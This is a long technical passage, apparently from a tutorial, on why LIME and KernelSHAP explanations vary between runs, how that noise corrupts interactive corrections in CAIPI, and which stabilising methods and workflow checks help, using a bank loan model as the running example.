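Teso and Kersting also gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory deep-learning course. The students followed a model that was learning to recognise 3 × 3 black-and-white images whose two top corners were white. They saw three sessions of five rounds each, with the same images and predictions in every session. The model was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. Only the explanations, which highlighted the two most relevant pixels, differed between sessions.

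| Session | Believed the model learned to classify correctly | Believed it learned the right rule | Wanted to test it on ten more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 11 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Explanations became correct from round four | 13 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Explanations stayed wrong | 5 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 7 of 17 |

In the third session, the students saw a model that seemed to have learned the wrong rule, and most of them reasonably distrusted it. With a noisy explainer, by contrast, the explanations of a model keep changing even though the model itself may have learned the right rule. Annotators might distrust that model just as much, but the questionnaire didn't test this.

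### How does explainer noise get into the training data?

Suppose LIME omits the broker channel from its explanation for a borrower who defaulted. The annotator sees only sensible reasons and judges the prediction right for the right reasons. CAIPI then adds the loan to the training data unchanged. The model gets one more example of a broker loan that ended in default, which strengthens the link the annotator would have wanted to break. CAIPI also removes the loan from the pool, so the annotator won't get another chance to notice the model's reliance on the broker channel there.

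The list can also include a feature the model doesn't use, such as the month of the application. When the annotator marks it, the program adds three copies to train the model to ignore it, which the model already does. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out that asking people to correct such artefacts deceives them and wastes their effort, because the model learns nothing from the answer. The copies may also have a side effect, since that borrower now counts four times in the training data.

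Active learning probably makes both mistakes more common, because it tends to pick cases the model is unsure about. In Hwang and colleagues' tests of KernelSHAP, these cases generally had the least stable explanations.

Running the explainer more than once per query can help because a single run may miss a spurious feature. Suppose the model relies on such a feature in all of 100 queries, and the feature appears in LIME's list in 70 percent of runs. Suppose also that the model's predictions are correct, the annotator marks the feature whenever it appears, and each correction produces three counterexamples. With one run per query, the annotator makes about 70 corrections, which produce about 210 useful counterexamples out of a possible 300.

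Now suppose the program runs LIME ten times per query and lists a feature only if it appears in at least five of the runs. The chance that the spurious feature makes the list is

P = Σ C(10, j) · 0.7ʲ · 0.3¹⁰⁻ʲ ≈ 0.953

where the sum runs over j from 5 to 10. The same 100 queries now give about 286 useful counterexamples.

The result depends heavily on how often the feature appears:

| Feature | Selection frequency | Counterexamples with one run | Counterexamples with at least 5 of 10 runs |
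|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious, strong influence | 70% | 210 | 286 |
| Spurious, moderate influence | 40% | 120 | 110 |
| Spurious, weaker influence | 30% | 90 | 45 |
| Not used by the model | 20% | 60 | 10 |

The five-of-ten rule prevents most of the needless corrections in the last row. But it also makes needed corrections less likely for any spurious feature that LIME selects less than about 42 percent of the time, including the bank's broker channel at 40 percent. This could eventually affect even a feature that starts at 70 percent, because LIME will presumably list it less often as corrections reduce the model's reliance on it. The rule, which helped in the early rounds, would then start to hinder correction of the remaining fault.

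### What remedies do Teso and Kersting suggest?

Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times for each prediction and kept the k features that appeared most often, which they say made its explanations much more stable. Their rule has no fixed threshold, so a feature that appears in 30 percent of runs can still make the list if fewer than k others appear more often. But for the refused applicant, the broker channel could still miss the top three after ten runs, because debt share, income and years in job might all appear more often. Ten runs also need ten times as many model queries as one, and the annotator has to wait for them.

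They also advise showing explanations only after some initial rounds of training, because a model that has seen very little data can have arbitrarily bad reasons for its predictions, which may confuse the annotator. The delay seems sensible, but further training doesn't remove LIME's sampling noise, which is a separate problem.

They suggest, but do not test, giving counterexamples less weight in training when annotators' corrections are incomplete or noisy. Lower weights limit the harm from bad corrections but weaken good ones just as much, unless the program can tell them apart. Selection frequency might help. If a feature appeared in four of ten runs, the program could give its counterexamples a weight of 0.4 rather than dropping the feature from the list.

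### How badly does faulty feedback affect the retrained model?

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. On a version of Fashion-MNIST with decoys, an uncorrected model scored 58.3 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for a model trained without decoys. The feedback came as *masks*, which mark the pixels a model should ignore. Some masks were correct, some covered only part of the decoy, and others were arbitrary. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the six methods they compared.

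| Method | Correct masks | Incomplete masks | Arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples, as in CAIPI | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
| RRR | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RBR | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |

The last three methods penalise the model during training if an explanation shows it relying on the marked pixels. They don't add counterexamples. CDEP's results look suspicious because it improved the model even when the feedback was meaningless.

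Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods are generally robust to imperfect feedback. That's hard to accept for counterexamples, which lost almost nine-tenths of their benefit when the masks were incomplete. The researchers convincingly attribute this loss to the part of the decoy that remains in each copy, which the model can keep using.

The same could happen with the bank's table. Suppose it also has a code for the office that handled each application, and the code identifies the careless broker as reliably as the channel does. If LIME lists the channel but not the code, the counterexamples change only the channel, and the model can still use the code to pick out the broker's loans. Noise in the explainer could easily cause this incomplete correction by dropping one of the two features from the list.

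Arbitrary masks did little harm to the model trained with CAIPI's counterexamples, so with this method, missing a spurious feature seems to do more harm than correcting an unused one, which mainly wastes the annotator's time. Randomising a useful column such as income would presumably do more damage than randomising a few arbitrary pixels, though. Friedrich and colleagues also found that CAIPI needed considerably more corrections than the other methods (RRR needed only a few dozen), so losing corrections to noise is a bigger problem for CAIPI users.

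Well-aimed counterexamples can also fail to remove a fault completely. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an image model that had learned to rely on a small marker. Adding the marker changed its prediction for 33.5 percent of pictures without cars, against 1.2 percent for a comparable clean model. Counterexamples aimed at the marker cut this to about 10 percent and raised accuracy on cars from 48.3 to 80.5 percent, but the model was still about eight times as sensitive to the marker as the clean one.

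In a doctoral thesis on CAIPI, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Slany (2025) proves that adding counterexamples to a random forest's tabular training data does not always lower the upper bound on the forest's error. Counterexamples are expected to help when the case they are based on resembles the rest of the data, but may not help when it is an outlier. Slany therefore proposes a filter that measures the median distance from a case to all the others and creates no counterexamples if that distance is too large. In simulations on datasets that included German credit applications, the filter could separate helpful counterexamples from unhelpful ones.

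The thesis also describes *catastrophic feedback forgetting*, in which a person's corrections carry too little weight for the retrained model to reflect them. An annotator may suspect this if they correct the broker channel and it disappears from the explanations, then returns a few rounds later. But explainer noise could also have caused the temporary disappearance.

Much of the research on imperfect feedback assumes that the person made the mistake. *DUE* (2024) mentions methods for human annotations that are inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent, and *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) cites theoretical work on teachers who don't always follow the rules. When the explainer is noisy, a careful annotator can respond correctly to a misleading list. A second annotator's check wouldn't reveal the problem if both saw the same list. None of these studies retrained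 models on corrections from different runs of the same explainer, so they don't show how much damage the noise does by itself.

### Can training avoid sampling altogether?

It can for some models. Teso and colleagues describe a later version of CAIPI that replaces LIME with Grad-CAM, which uses a neural network's internal calculations and needs no random samples. This version also replaces the counterexamples with a penalty adapted from RRR, short for "right for the right reasons". In its original form, RRR minimises

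prediction error + λ Σ (mᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ)²

where mᵢ is 1 if the annotator marked feature i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how much the model's output changes when the feature changes slightly. The penalty therefore makes the model less sensitive to the marked features. It requires a model with usable gradients, such as a neural network, so a bank that uses decision trees couldn't apply it.

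An explainer without sampling noise can also be wrong in the same way every time. In an example from Friedrich and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, Grad-CAM did not highlight the decoy even though the model clearly relied on it. An annotator will catch a decoy in many of the 100 queries if LIME lists it in 70 percent of runs, but can't correct one that the explainer never shows.

Training against one explainer can also make that explainer's results look better than another's. On the clothing pictures, RRR reduced a score for how strongly explanations highlighted the decoy from 25 to 0 percent when the explanations came from the gradients that RRR penalises, but only from 58 to 27 percent when they came from LIME. The retrained model's test accuracy was as high as that of a model trained without decoys, so at least some of LIME's remaining highlighting may have been a false alarm,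 which would have led an annotator who trusted it to keep correcting a fault that was mostly gone.

Gradients are themselves unstable, because a tiny change in the input can alter them sharply. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) proposes R4, which penalises the largest gradient in a region around each training example instead of the gradient at one point. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy for the group of cases on which each model did worst was 63 percent with RRR and between 67 and 78 percent with the three versions of R4. One version also still performed well on decoy digits when most of the masks were missing, while older methods quickly got worse.

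Ghitu and colleagues also tested whether making explanations steadier is enough to improve a model, by smoothing the gradients before applying the RRR penalty. Across five datasets, this changed accuracy on the worst group by between −3 and +4 percentage points, less than the typical variation between training runs. Steadier explanations therefore did not clearly produce better models, although the test smoothed gradients rather than reducing LIME's sampling noise.

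All of these training methods need someone to say which features are irrelevant. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) replaces the annotator with a second model that learns to produce the masks, since human-made masks are expensive and sometimes inaccurate. That wouldn't help the bank, because the old loans contain no sign that it has since dropped the broker. The bank's staff know the broker is gone, but they can correct the model only if the broker channel appears in an explanation they see.

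## Which methods make explanations steadier, and what do they give up?

The simplest way to stop an explanation from changing is to fix the random seed. If the model, settings, reference data and software also stayed the same, the bank's officers would see the same list every time they opened the refused applicant's file, and an appeal would produce the same reasons as the original letter.

But a fixed seed only repeats one of many possible runs. If that run leaves the broker channel out of the top three, as 60 percent of runs do, every rerun will leave it out too. Using the same seed for every applicant can also make KernelSHAP draw the same background rows each time. If those rows contain unusually many broker loans, the channel's attribution will probably be too low for everyone who applied through a broker.

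Reducing the sampling error takes more work. Some methods bring each run closer to the explanation that unlimited samples would give. Others make the lists steadier by changing that explanation, which is riskier.

### How many samples are enough?

Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so LIME's default of 5,000 would become 20,000. That may take only seconds for the bank's loan model, but it can be impractical for a large neural network. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) explained an image classifier's predictions. Computing time rose in proportion to the number of samples, and a limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100. Three runs at that setting highlighted noticeably different parts of the same photograph of a dog.

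Averaging ten runs takes about as much computation as one run with ten times the samples, and reduces the sampling error by about the same factor, √10 or roughly 3.2. The spread of separate runs also shows how noisy each one is, but averaging doesn't remove errors they share. For example, LIME's final regression shrinks large coefficients, and shrinks them more when the samples have little total weight, so the average of many small runs can stay too low. If the library has already cut each explanation to ten features, some runs will have no number for a feature that others list, so it's better to average all 20 attributions before ranking them. CAIPI's ten-run vote instead counts how often a feature appears and ignores the size of its attribution.

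Neither approach gives users a rule for when to stop. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, addressed this with a statistical test. They first demonstrated the instability by running ordinary LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, using 1,000 samples per run and listing five features each time. Only three features appeared in every list, and their order changed between runs.

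S-LIME (Stabilized-LIME) applies its test each time LIME adds a feature. The regression adds whichever feature is most correlated with the part of the predictions it hasn't yet explained. If the two best candidates have estimated correlations ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, S-LIME accepts the first only when

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z_α √(2s²/n)

Here n is the number of samples, s² is the variance of the difference for a single sample, and z_α sets how sure the user wants to be. The 2 is there because a second run would have its own sampling error. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates a new sample size and starts again:

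n′ = n (z_α / z)²

where z is the current gap divided by the square root above. Suppose z is 0.8 with 1,000 samples, and the user wants 95 percent confidence, for which z_α is 1.645. S-LIME would then draw about 4,200 samples.

The average Jaccard index for the top five features rose from 0.80 with LIME to 0.84 with S-LIME across 50 breast-cancer cases, with 20 runs each. The gain was much larger for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 hourly measurements, where the index rose from 0.34 to 0.99.

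These comparisons give S-LIME an advantage, because LIME always had 1,000 samples while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer data and 100,000 for sepsis. They don't show how much of the gain LIME would have achieved with the same number of samples. S-LIME adds a way to use extra samples only on the cases that need them.

S-LIME also needs a cap on the number of samples, because no number will separate two features that matter equally. At the cap, it makes a final pass without the test and returns a list anyway. This could easily happen with the refused applicant, whose debt share and income have the same average attribution over runs A and B. A user who sees only the list wouldn't know that the order of those two features is arbitrary.

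*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) keeps the estimates of LIME and KernelSHAP but gives each one a Bayesian credible interval, a range that probably contains the true value. If the importance of debt share is 0.10 ± 0.04 and that of income is 0.08 ± 0.04, a reader can see that their order is uncertain. The method also estimates how many more samples are needed to narrow an interval to a chosen width.

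The interval shows the uncertainty in each run's estimate but doesn't make the estimates steadier. It covers only the uncertainty in estimating the answer for the chosen neighbourhood, so a bad choice can produce a narrow interval around a misleading number. The interval also may not help readers make better decisions, since uncertainty ranges didn't do so in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

### Can KernelSHAP get more from the same budget?

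Choosing subsets more carefully can make KernelSHAP much more accurate without more model queries. The SHAP library already does this in two ways. With *paired sampling*, whenever it draws a subset of features, it also uses the complement, so every feature is present in exactly half of the samples. It also avoids repeats by evaluating all subsets of a given size when the limit on model queries allows.

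*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which changes how likely the program is to draw each subset. In basic KernelSHAP, the probability of drawing a subset of size s from M features is proportional to 1/[s(M − s)], which favours very small and very large subsets. With the bank's 20 features, about 30 percent of the draws have size 1 or 19, although only 40 such subsets exist. Leverage SHAP gives every size the same chance, so about 11 percent of its draws have those sizes. The name comes from *leverage scores*, which measure how much a regression depends on each row of its data.

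The researchers compared the methods on eight datasets, using tree models whose exact Shapley values they could calculate. The table gives the median squared error relative to the size of the true attributions for four of the datasets, with ten subset evaluations per feature.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | SHAP library's version | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.0177 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
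| Census income | 0.0412 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| NHANES health survey | 0.0380 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 0.0876 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

On average, Leverage SHAP cut the squared error of the SHAP library's version by about half. This is roughly the same gain as doubling the sample size, and it reduces the typical error in an attribution by about 30 percent. That is a worthwhile improvement for a small change in the code, though the SHAP library had already made a larger one.

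Better subset sampling can't help when the noise comes from the background rows, as it did in Hwang and colleagues' study of 45,000 borrowers. Only more background rows, or a fixed set of them, would steady those explanations, but a set compressed with K-Means can produce explanations far from those computed with all the rows.

Researchers are still refining these estimators. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sample size on the order of M log²M is enough for Leverage SHAP, compared with M log⁴M for KernelSHAP. Both are sufficient sizes, so KernelSHAP may need fewer samples in practice. The algorithm in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) performs about as well as the improved KernelSHAP in the R package shapr. Its main benefit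 is that it can estimate each attribution's variance, which falls to zero once the algorithm has evaluated every subset. *ShapleyOG* (2026) introduces an estimator based on Gaussian processes.

### When can a program avoid sampling subsets?

For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values directly from the splits in the trees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an overview of these methods, describes TreeSHAP as exact for trees and KernelSHAP as the default for arbitrary models. If the bank's model is a set of boosted trees, the bank has little reason to accept noise from sampled subsets.

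However, an exact calculation is exact only for one definition of the attribution. The overview points out that different estimators are best suited to slightly different definitions of the Shapley value, particularly of what it means for a feature to be absent. So TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP can disagree even when neither has any sampling error. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that researchers comparing two definitions can also mistake estimator noise for a real difference, which exact calculation prevents.

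Exact values are harder to compute for neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents a tool, VeriSHAP, that can calculate them for some networks. A single run of KernelSHAP was much faster, but didn't show how large its error might be. Repeating it 100 times to estimate the error took 346 seconds on the Mushroom dataset, 123 on Default and 351 on Auto. VeriSHAP computed the exact values in less time on Mushroom and Auto, so checking an approximate answer can take longer than computing the exact one. However, the comparison used the largest samples that fitted in memory, and a team could learn a lot about the noise from far fewer than 100 runs.

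### What does a wider neighbourhood cost?

LIME's explanation depends on how large a neighbourhood the user chooses, so it has no single correct answer to converge to. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) uses this choice to make explanations steadier. In a simple example with one feature, widening LIME's kernel made the explanations more stable, as measured by the CSI, but lowered the R² of the linear fit.

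OptiLIME asks the user for a minimum acceptable fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and looks for the widest kernel that still achieves it. Since both the fit and the stability vary randomly from run to run, it uses a search method designed for noisy functions. It scores each kernel width by

- R², if R² is at or below the target T
- 2T − R², if R² is above the target

The score is highest when the fit exactly meets the target. In the example, the search tried 20 random widths and then 40 that looked more promising, so one explanation took about 60 runs of LIME.

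A wide neighbourhood can understate a feature's local effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the risk predicted by a bank's model is flat below a debt share of 35 percent, rises by 2 percentage points for each extra point of debt share between 35 and 45 percent, and is flat again above that. For an applicant with a debt share of exactly 40 percent, a straight line fitted within 5 points has the correct slope of 2.0. A line fitted to evenly spread samples within 20 points has a slope of only 0.73, because most of those samples come from the flat parts.

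The wide fit still has an R² of 0.86. A user who set the target at 0.85 would accept it and get an explanation that understates the effect of debt share by almost two-thirds. R² measures how well the line fits the whole neighbourhood, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the slope is correct at the applicant's data point.

Visani and colleagues also tested OptiLIME on a model that predicts the risk of death from health data on 14,407 people. Going from age 65 to 66 raised the surrogate's risk score by 3.56 points for one person, while going from 49 to 50 raised it by only 0.79 for another. A kernel wide enough to cover both ages would probably have made the two explanations more alike, but less accurate for at least one of the two people.

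Making the kernel narrower doesn't always improve the fit. In *S-LIME* (a different method from Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME), Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) ran LIME on a random forest that classifies wines. With a very narrow kernel, all of LIME's coefficients were zero. LIME draws its samples before weighting them, so a narrow kernel puts nearly all the weight on the case itself and leaves the regression almost nothing to learn from. The R² in their examples never rose above about 0.6, and it didn't change steadily with the kernel width. OptiLIME couldn't reach a target R² of 0.9 on such a case. Its score would then favour whichever width fits best, so users have to check the R² they got.

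Gaudel and colleagues propose drawing the samples close to the case and weighting them equally. This works well for smooth models, but a random forest's predictions are flat between its thresholds, so they don't change within a small enough neighbourhood of any applicant. Even a perfect local explanation would then give every feature zero importance. For such models, the researchers suggest a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based explanation.

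### Can prior knowledge or real cases replace samples?

BayLIME makes LIME steadier by mixing the new samples with what the user already believes. With a single feature and equally weighted samples, its coefficient is

β = [ λ / (λ + αwn) ] μ₀ + [ αwn / (λ + αwn) ] β̂

Here μ₀ is the coefficient the user expects, β̂ is the estimate from the n new samples, w is the weight of each sample, α reflects how precisely a linear model fits the samples, and λ is how confident the user is in μ₀. The formula is a weighted average of μ₀ and β̂. Random sampling affects only β̂, so the explanation varies less when μ₀ gets more weight.

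Suppose the bank's developers believe that the application channel has no effect, and give that belief twice the weight of the new samples. LIME's estimates of the channel's effect average 0.06 and vary by 0.02 between runs, while BayLIME's average 0.02 and vary by about 0.007. BayLIME's explanation is three times as steady, but it shows only a third of the broker's true influence. Rerunning BayLIME won't reveal the mistake, because every run uses the same belief.

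Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad". In their results, BayLIME was more consistent than LIME only when it had an informative prior. With hardly any samples, its explanations could then be very consistent because they mostly repeated the prior. As more samples came in, consistency could fall before rising again.

A prior from an independent source can still improve an explanation. In a test on two image classifiers with planted triggers (small patterns that cause a wrong prediction), a separate detection tool gave BayLIME a rough guess at each trigger's location. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the trigger, BayLIME scored 0.406 and 0.637, compared with 0.385 and 0.599 for LIME. The tool's guesses helped a little even though they scored only 0.000 and 0.150 on their own.

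Zhao and colleagues also suggest building the prior from LIME's explanations of similar cases. This is convenient for a bank with thousands of past explanations, but the prior would pull an unusual applicant's explanation toward those of more typical applicants. If LIME had often missed the broker before, the prior would make the new explanation more likely to miss it too.

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan introduced in 2019, removes the random samples. Zhou and colleagues describe how it groups the existing training data into clusters and explains a case using real data points instead of synthetic ones. The same case therefore always gets the same explanation. DLIME needs access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have, and Visani and colleagues point out that it can approximate the model badly where there are few training points. If only nine past applicants resemble the refused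 one, they are too few to separate the effects of 20 features, but the explanation would still be the same every time.

Little evidence shows which of these versions of LIME is best. The S-LIME and BayLIME papers each compare their method's stability with that of standard LIME. Zhao and colleagues argue that a direct comparison with DLIME wouldn't be meaningful because DLIME can't use prior knowledge. The 2026 stability studies by Conti, Patel, Yaacov and their colleagues tested standard LIME rather than these variants.

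### What can an explanation reveal once the noise is gone?

A program that listed "income, age, loan amount" for every applicant would be perfectly stable, but its output would not depend on the model. Requiring an explanation to depend on the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because a program could "explain" a prediction by repeating it, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. That answer is true, specific to the case and the same every time, but it gives the reader no new information.

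Günther and colleagues propose a stricter test. Suppose someone knows the general type of model the bank uses and that the refused applicant's estimate is 0.62. Many models of that type would give this estimate. The explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation *informative* if the remaining models are less flexible as a group than the group was before.

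They measure flexibility by how well a group of models F can match random labels, a quantity called *Rademacher complexity*:

Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The xᵢ are n randomly drawn inputs, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the remaining models can match random labels as well as before, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model might treat other people.

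SHAP provably fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when every value is calculated exactly. This is because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average prediction and on its predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each of the n other people in a tiny region that shares no feature value with the applicant, and give them any score without changing the average or the applicant's SHAP values. So two banks could give an applicant the same estimate and the same SHAP values while scoring everyone else completely differently.

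SHAP is informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth, because a small tree has too few regions to adjust its predictions so freely. The theorem doesn't quantify how informative it is. Real models often fall between a small tree and a fully flexible model. A set of 100 shallow trees, for example, is limited but much more flexible than one of them. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

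Their result for deep trees also assumes continuous features, which almost never take the same value for two people. In the bank's data, thousands of applicants share the value "broker", so the prediction for one can affect the SHAP values of another. The proof doesn't directly apply to the feature that matters most in this example.

A more basic objection is that an explanation can be useful without being informative in this sense. For models that add up a separate function for each feature, SHAP recovers exactly what each feature contributed compared with its average contribution. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is still uninformative if those functions can be arbitrarily jagged, because the contribution of a debt share of 41 percent then gives no information about the contribution of a share of 40 percent. The explanation might still satisfy a loan officer who wants to know how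 the model arrived at one estimate.

The researchers anticipate this objection and reply that explainers work by testing the model on other inputs, so it is fair to judge the explanations by what they reveal about those inputs. That reply is convincing for a developer, who usually wants to learn from a few applicants how the model treats many. According to Günther and colleagues, collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative. They also doubt that such explanations, in their present form, are suitable for audits or for meeting the explanation requirements of the European Union's AI Act.

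They suggest adding information to the explanation. The bank could disclose that its model is a tree of limited depth, or guarantee that the explanation changes little for similar applicants. In the second case, it would supply a radius r and a limit δ such that

‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ δ ‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y within distance r of the applicant, where E is the explanation. The researchers prove that such a guarantee makes gradient explanations informative for models whose gradients are bounded. It has to hold for every input in the region, so comparing a few neighbours isn't enough to establish it. Getting the same list on every rerun doesn't establish it either.

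### When should similar applicants get different explanations?

Explanations for two similar applicants should differ when the model treats the applicants differently, and a developer can check directly whether it does. If the applicants differ only in their debt shares, 39 and 41 percent, the developer can get the model's estimates at 39, 39.5, 40, 40.5 and 41 percent with five queries and no random sampling. If the estimate jumps from 0.50 to 0.62 at 40 percent, a method that gave both applicants the same explanation would hide the jump.

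If the estimate rises smoothly from 0.60 to 0.62, a large change in the explanation must have another cause. It may come from sampling noise, which more samples would reduce, or from LIME's bins. If 40 percent is the boundary between two quartiles, the two applicants fall in different bins. LIME compares each applicant's bin with everything outside it, so the two coefficients measure different comparisons and would differ even with unlimited samples. Turning the bins off would show whether they are responsible.

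The five queries change only debt share, so they can miss an effect that depends on another feature. Running them also doesn't determine what a reader should see when the model behaves erratically. In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2023) consider the case where a feature's effect changes direction close to the applicant. They argue that it makes little sense to advise one person to raise their salary to get a loan and a very similar person to lower it.

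LINEX creates several versions of the neighbourhood by resampling and fits a linear model to each. The final coefficient is the sum of the fits. LINEX adjusts each fit, within a fixed limit, to bring that sum as close as possible to the value that best matches the fit's own version. Suppose two versions would give the loan amount coefficients of +0.05 and −0.03. The two fits reach the limit in opposite directions and cancel, so the final coefficient is zero. LIME would give roughly the average, 0.01. If the two coefficients were +0.05 and +0.02, LINEX would give +0.02.

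In the researchers' tests, LINEX's explanations were much more consistent between similar cases than LIME's, and matched the model's predictions about as well. A zero for loan size is a sensible answer for an applicant deciding what to change, because a slightly larger or smaller loan could have the opposite effect from the one they expect, but it could also hide a fault from a developer. If the model's risk estimate falls as a loan approaches €18,000 and rises just beyond it, the model may have learned from too few loans of that size, and the developer would want to see the reversal.

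## What checks should a team build into its workflow?

Steadier explainers still leave some variation, and some of them get their steadiness by hiding real effects, so a team needs checks around whichever explainer it uses. This procedure works for LIME, KernelSHAP and their variants:

1. Record the model version, the explainer's settings and library version, the background data, the seed, and every attribution. If a later explanation of the same case differs, the team can then find out whether the model, the data or only the seed changed.
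2. Measure the noise floor on a sample of cases, such as ten runs on each of 50 applicants. Without it, nobody can tell a real change in an attribution from a rerun.
3. Repeat the explanation whenever a decision depends on the list. One run can't show which of its features would survive another seed.
4. Report how often each feature appeared, or give an interval for its attribution, so that readers can tell a reliable reason from a lucky one.
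5. Withhold any ranking that the runs don't support, because readers will act on the order if they see one.
6. Confirm a suspected fault by changing the feature or retraining without it. Even a perfectly repeatable explanation can be wrong.

For step 1, AWS's *Parameters to Monitor Attribution Drift* shows how many settings can matter. It covers a monitoring service that runs KernelSHAP, and lists the background rows, the number of samples, and whether attributions are in probabilities or log-odds. An attribution of 0.3 means different things on those two scales. The list has no setting for the seed, so users of a service like this may not be able to reproduce its attributions and should save them as well as the settings.

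The reruns in step 2 should vary everything that varies in normal use. If the bank draws new background rows for each explanation, the reruns should too. If the broker channel's attribution then has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, 95 percent of pairs of runs on an unchanged model will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 0.02, or about 0.055. A smaller change between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that the model changed. The team should also check its noisiest cases, since a median can be perfect even when almost half of the lists change.

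It also makes sense to try the explainer on a model with known behaviour first. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a test that runs LIME on a model whose output always rises with one feature, and checks that LIME gives that feature a positive coefficient. The researchers added this test after catching a mistake during development.

### How many appearances should count as a warning?

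Suppose a faulty feature, one that the model uses but shouldn't, makes the top-k list in 60 percent of runs, while a harmless feature makes it in 10 percent. The team runs the explainer ten times and investigates any feature that appears often enough. If the runs are independent, the formula behind the earlier five-of-ten rule gives these chances:

| Appearances needed | Chance of flagging the faulty feature | Chance of flagging a harmless feature |
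|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 65% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 26% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 7% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 63% | 0.01% |

Requiring a feature to appear in a majority of runs misses the fault more than a third of the time. Three appearances is a better threshold if checking a flagged feature is quick. With ten harmless features in the table, the team should expect 0.7 false alarms per case at a threshold of three and 0.13 at four, so four may be better if each check takes a day of someone's time.

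A flagged feature still needs investigation, because many flags can be false. Suppose 5 out of every 100 features are faulty. At a threshold of three, the team would flag about 4.9 of the 5 faulty features and 6.7 of the 95 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags would be false. A harmless feature has a 5.7 percent chance of appearing exactly three times, compared with 4.2 percent for a faulty one, so a count of three slightly favors the feature being harmless even before the team considers how rare faults are.

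The best threshold also depends on the selection frequencies. The bank's broker channel appears in 40 percent of runs, so a threshold of three would catch it 83 percent of the time. If the minor features appear in 2 percent of runs, as in the earlier debugging example, a threshold of two is better because it catches the channel 95 percent of the time and flags each minor feature 1.6 percent of the time. A team can use the noise-floor runs to estimate how often ordinary features appear, but it can't know in advance how often an undiscovered fault will appear.

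All of these figures assume independent runs. Repeating a run with the same seed adds no information. Changing the seed but keeping the same random set of background rows leaves the runs sharing any error that comes from those rows. If whether a feature is selected has a correlation of 0.2 between runs, ten runs estimate its selection frequency about as precisely as 3.6 independent runs would (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)).

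Even ten independent runs give only a rough estimate of how often a feature is selected. If a feature appears in six of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for that frequency is about 31 to 83 percent. A report should therefore give the count, "6 of 10 runs", rather than "60 percent", which sounds more precise than it is.

### When should the team withhold a ranking?

The team can treat the order of two features as a hypothesis to test. If d̄ is the average difference between their attributions over m runs, and s is the standard deviation of that difference, the test statistic is

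z = d̄ / (s / √m)

Suppose ten runs on the refused applicant give average attributions of 0.170 for missed payments, 0.052 for debt share and 0.048 for income, and s is 0.028 for each pair. Missed payments leads debt share by about 13 standard errors, so the bank can rely on its first place. Debt share leads income by less than half a standard error. A gap that small would need about 190 runs to reach 1.96 standard errors, which would hardly be worth the computation. The bank can list missed payments first and the other two in no particular order. If it tests many pairs, it needs a stricter cutoff, because some pairs will pass by chance.

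Tests like this often fail to confirm even the top-ranked feature. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) reports tests of SHAP and LIME rankings on 30 inputs from each of several datasets. With the error rate set at 5 percent, the tests could not confirm the leading feature for more than a quarter of inputs. In the best case, they confirmed the order of the top six. An unconfirmed ranking may still be correct, and more samples might confirm it, but readers shouldn't treat it as settled until then.

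### How can the team confirm a fault?

The simplest test is to change the applicant's channel from "broker" to "branch" and query the model again. If the estimate falls from 0.62 to 0.58, the model uses the channel for this applicant, and the result contains no sampling noise. Repeating this for every past broker applicant takes one extra query per applicant, while a single LIME explanation takes thousands. It also shows how many refusals would become approvals, which is closer to what the bank needs to know than an average attribution.

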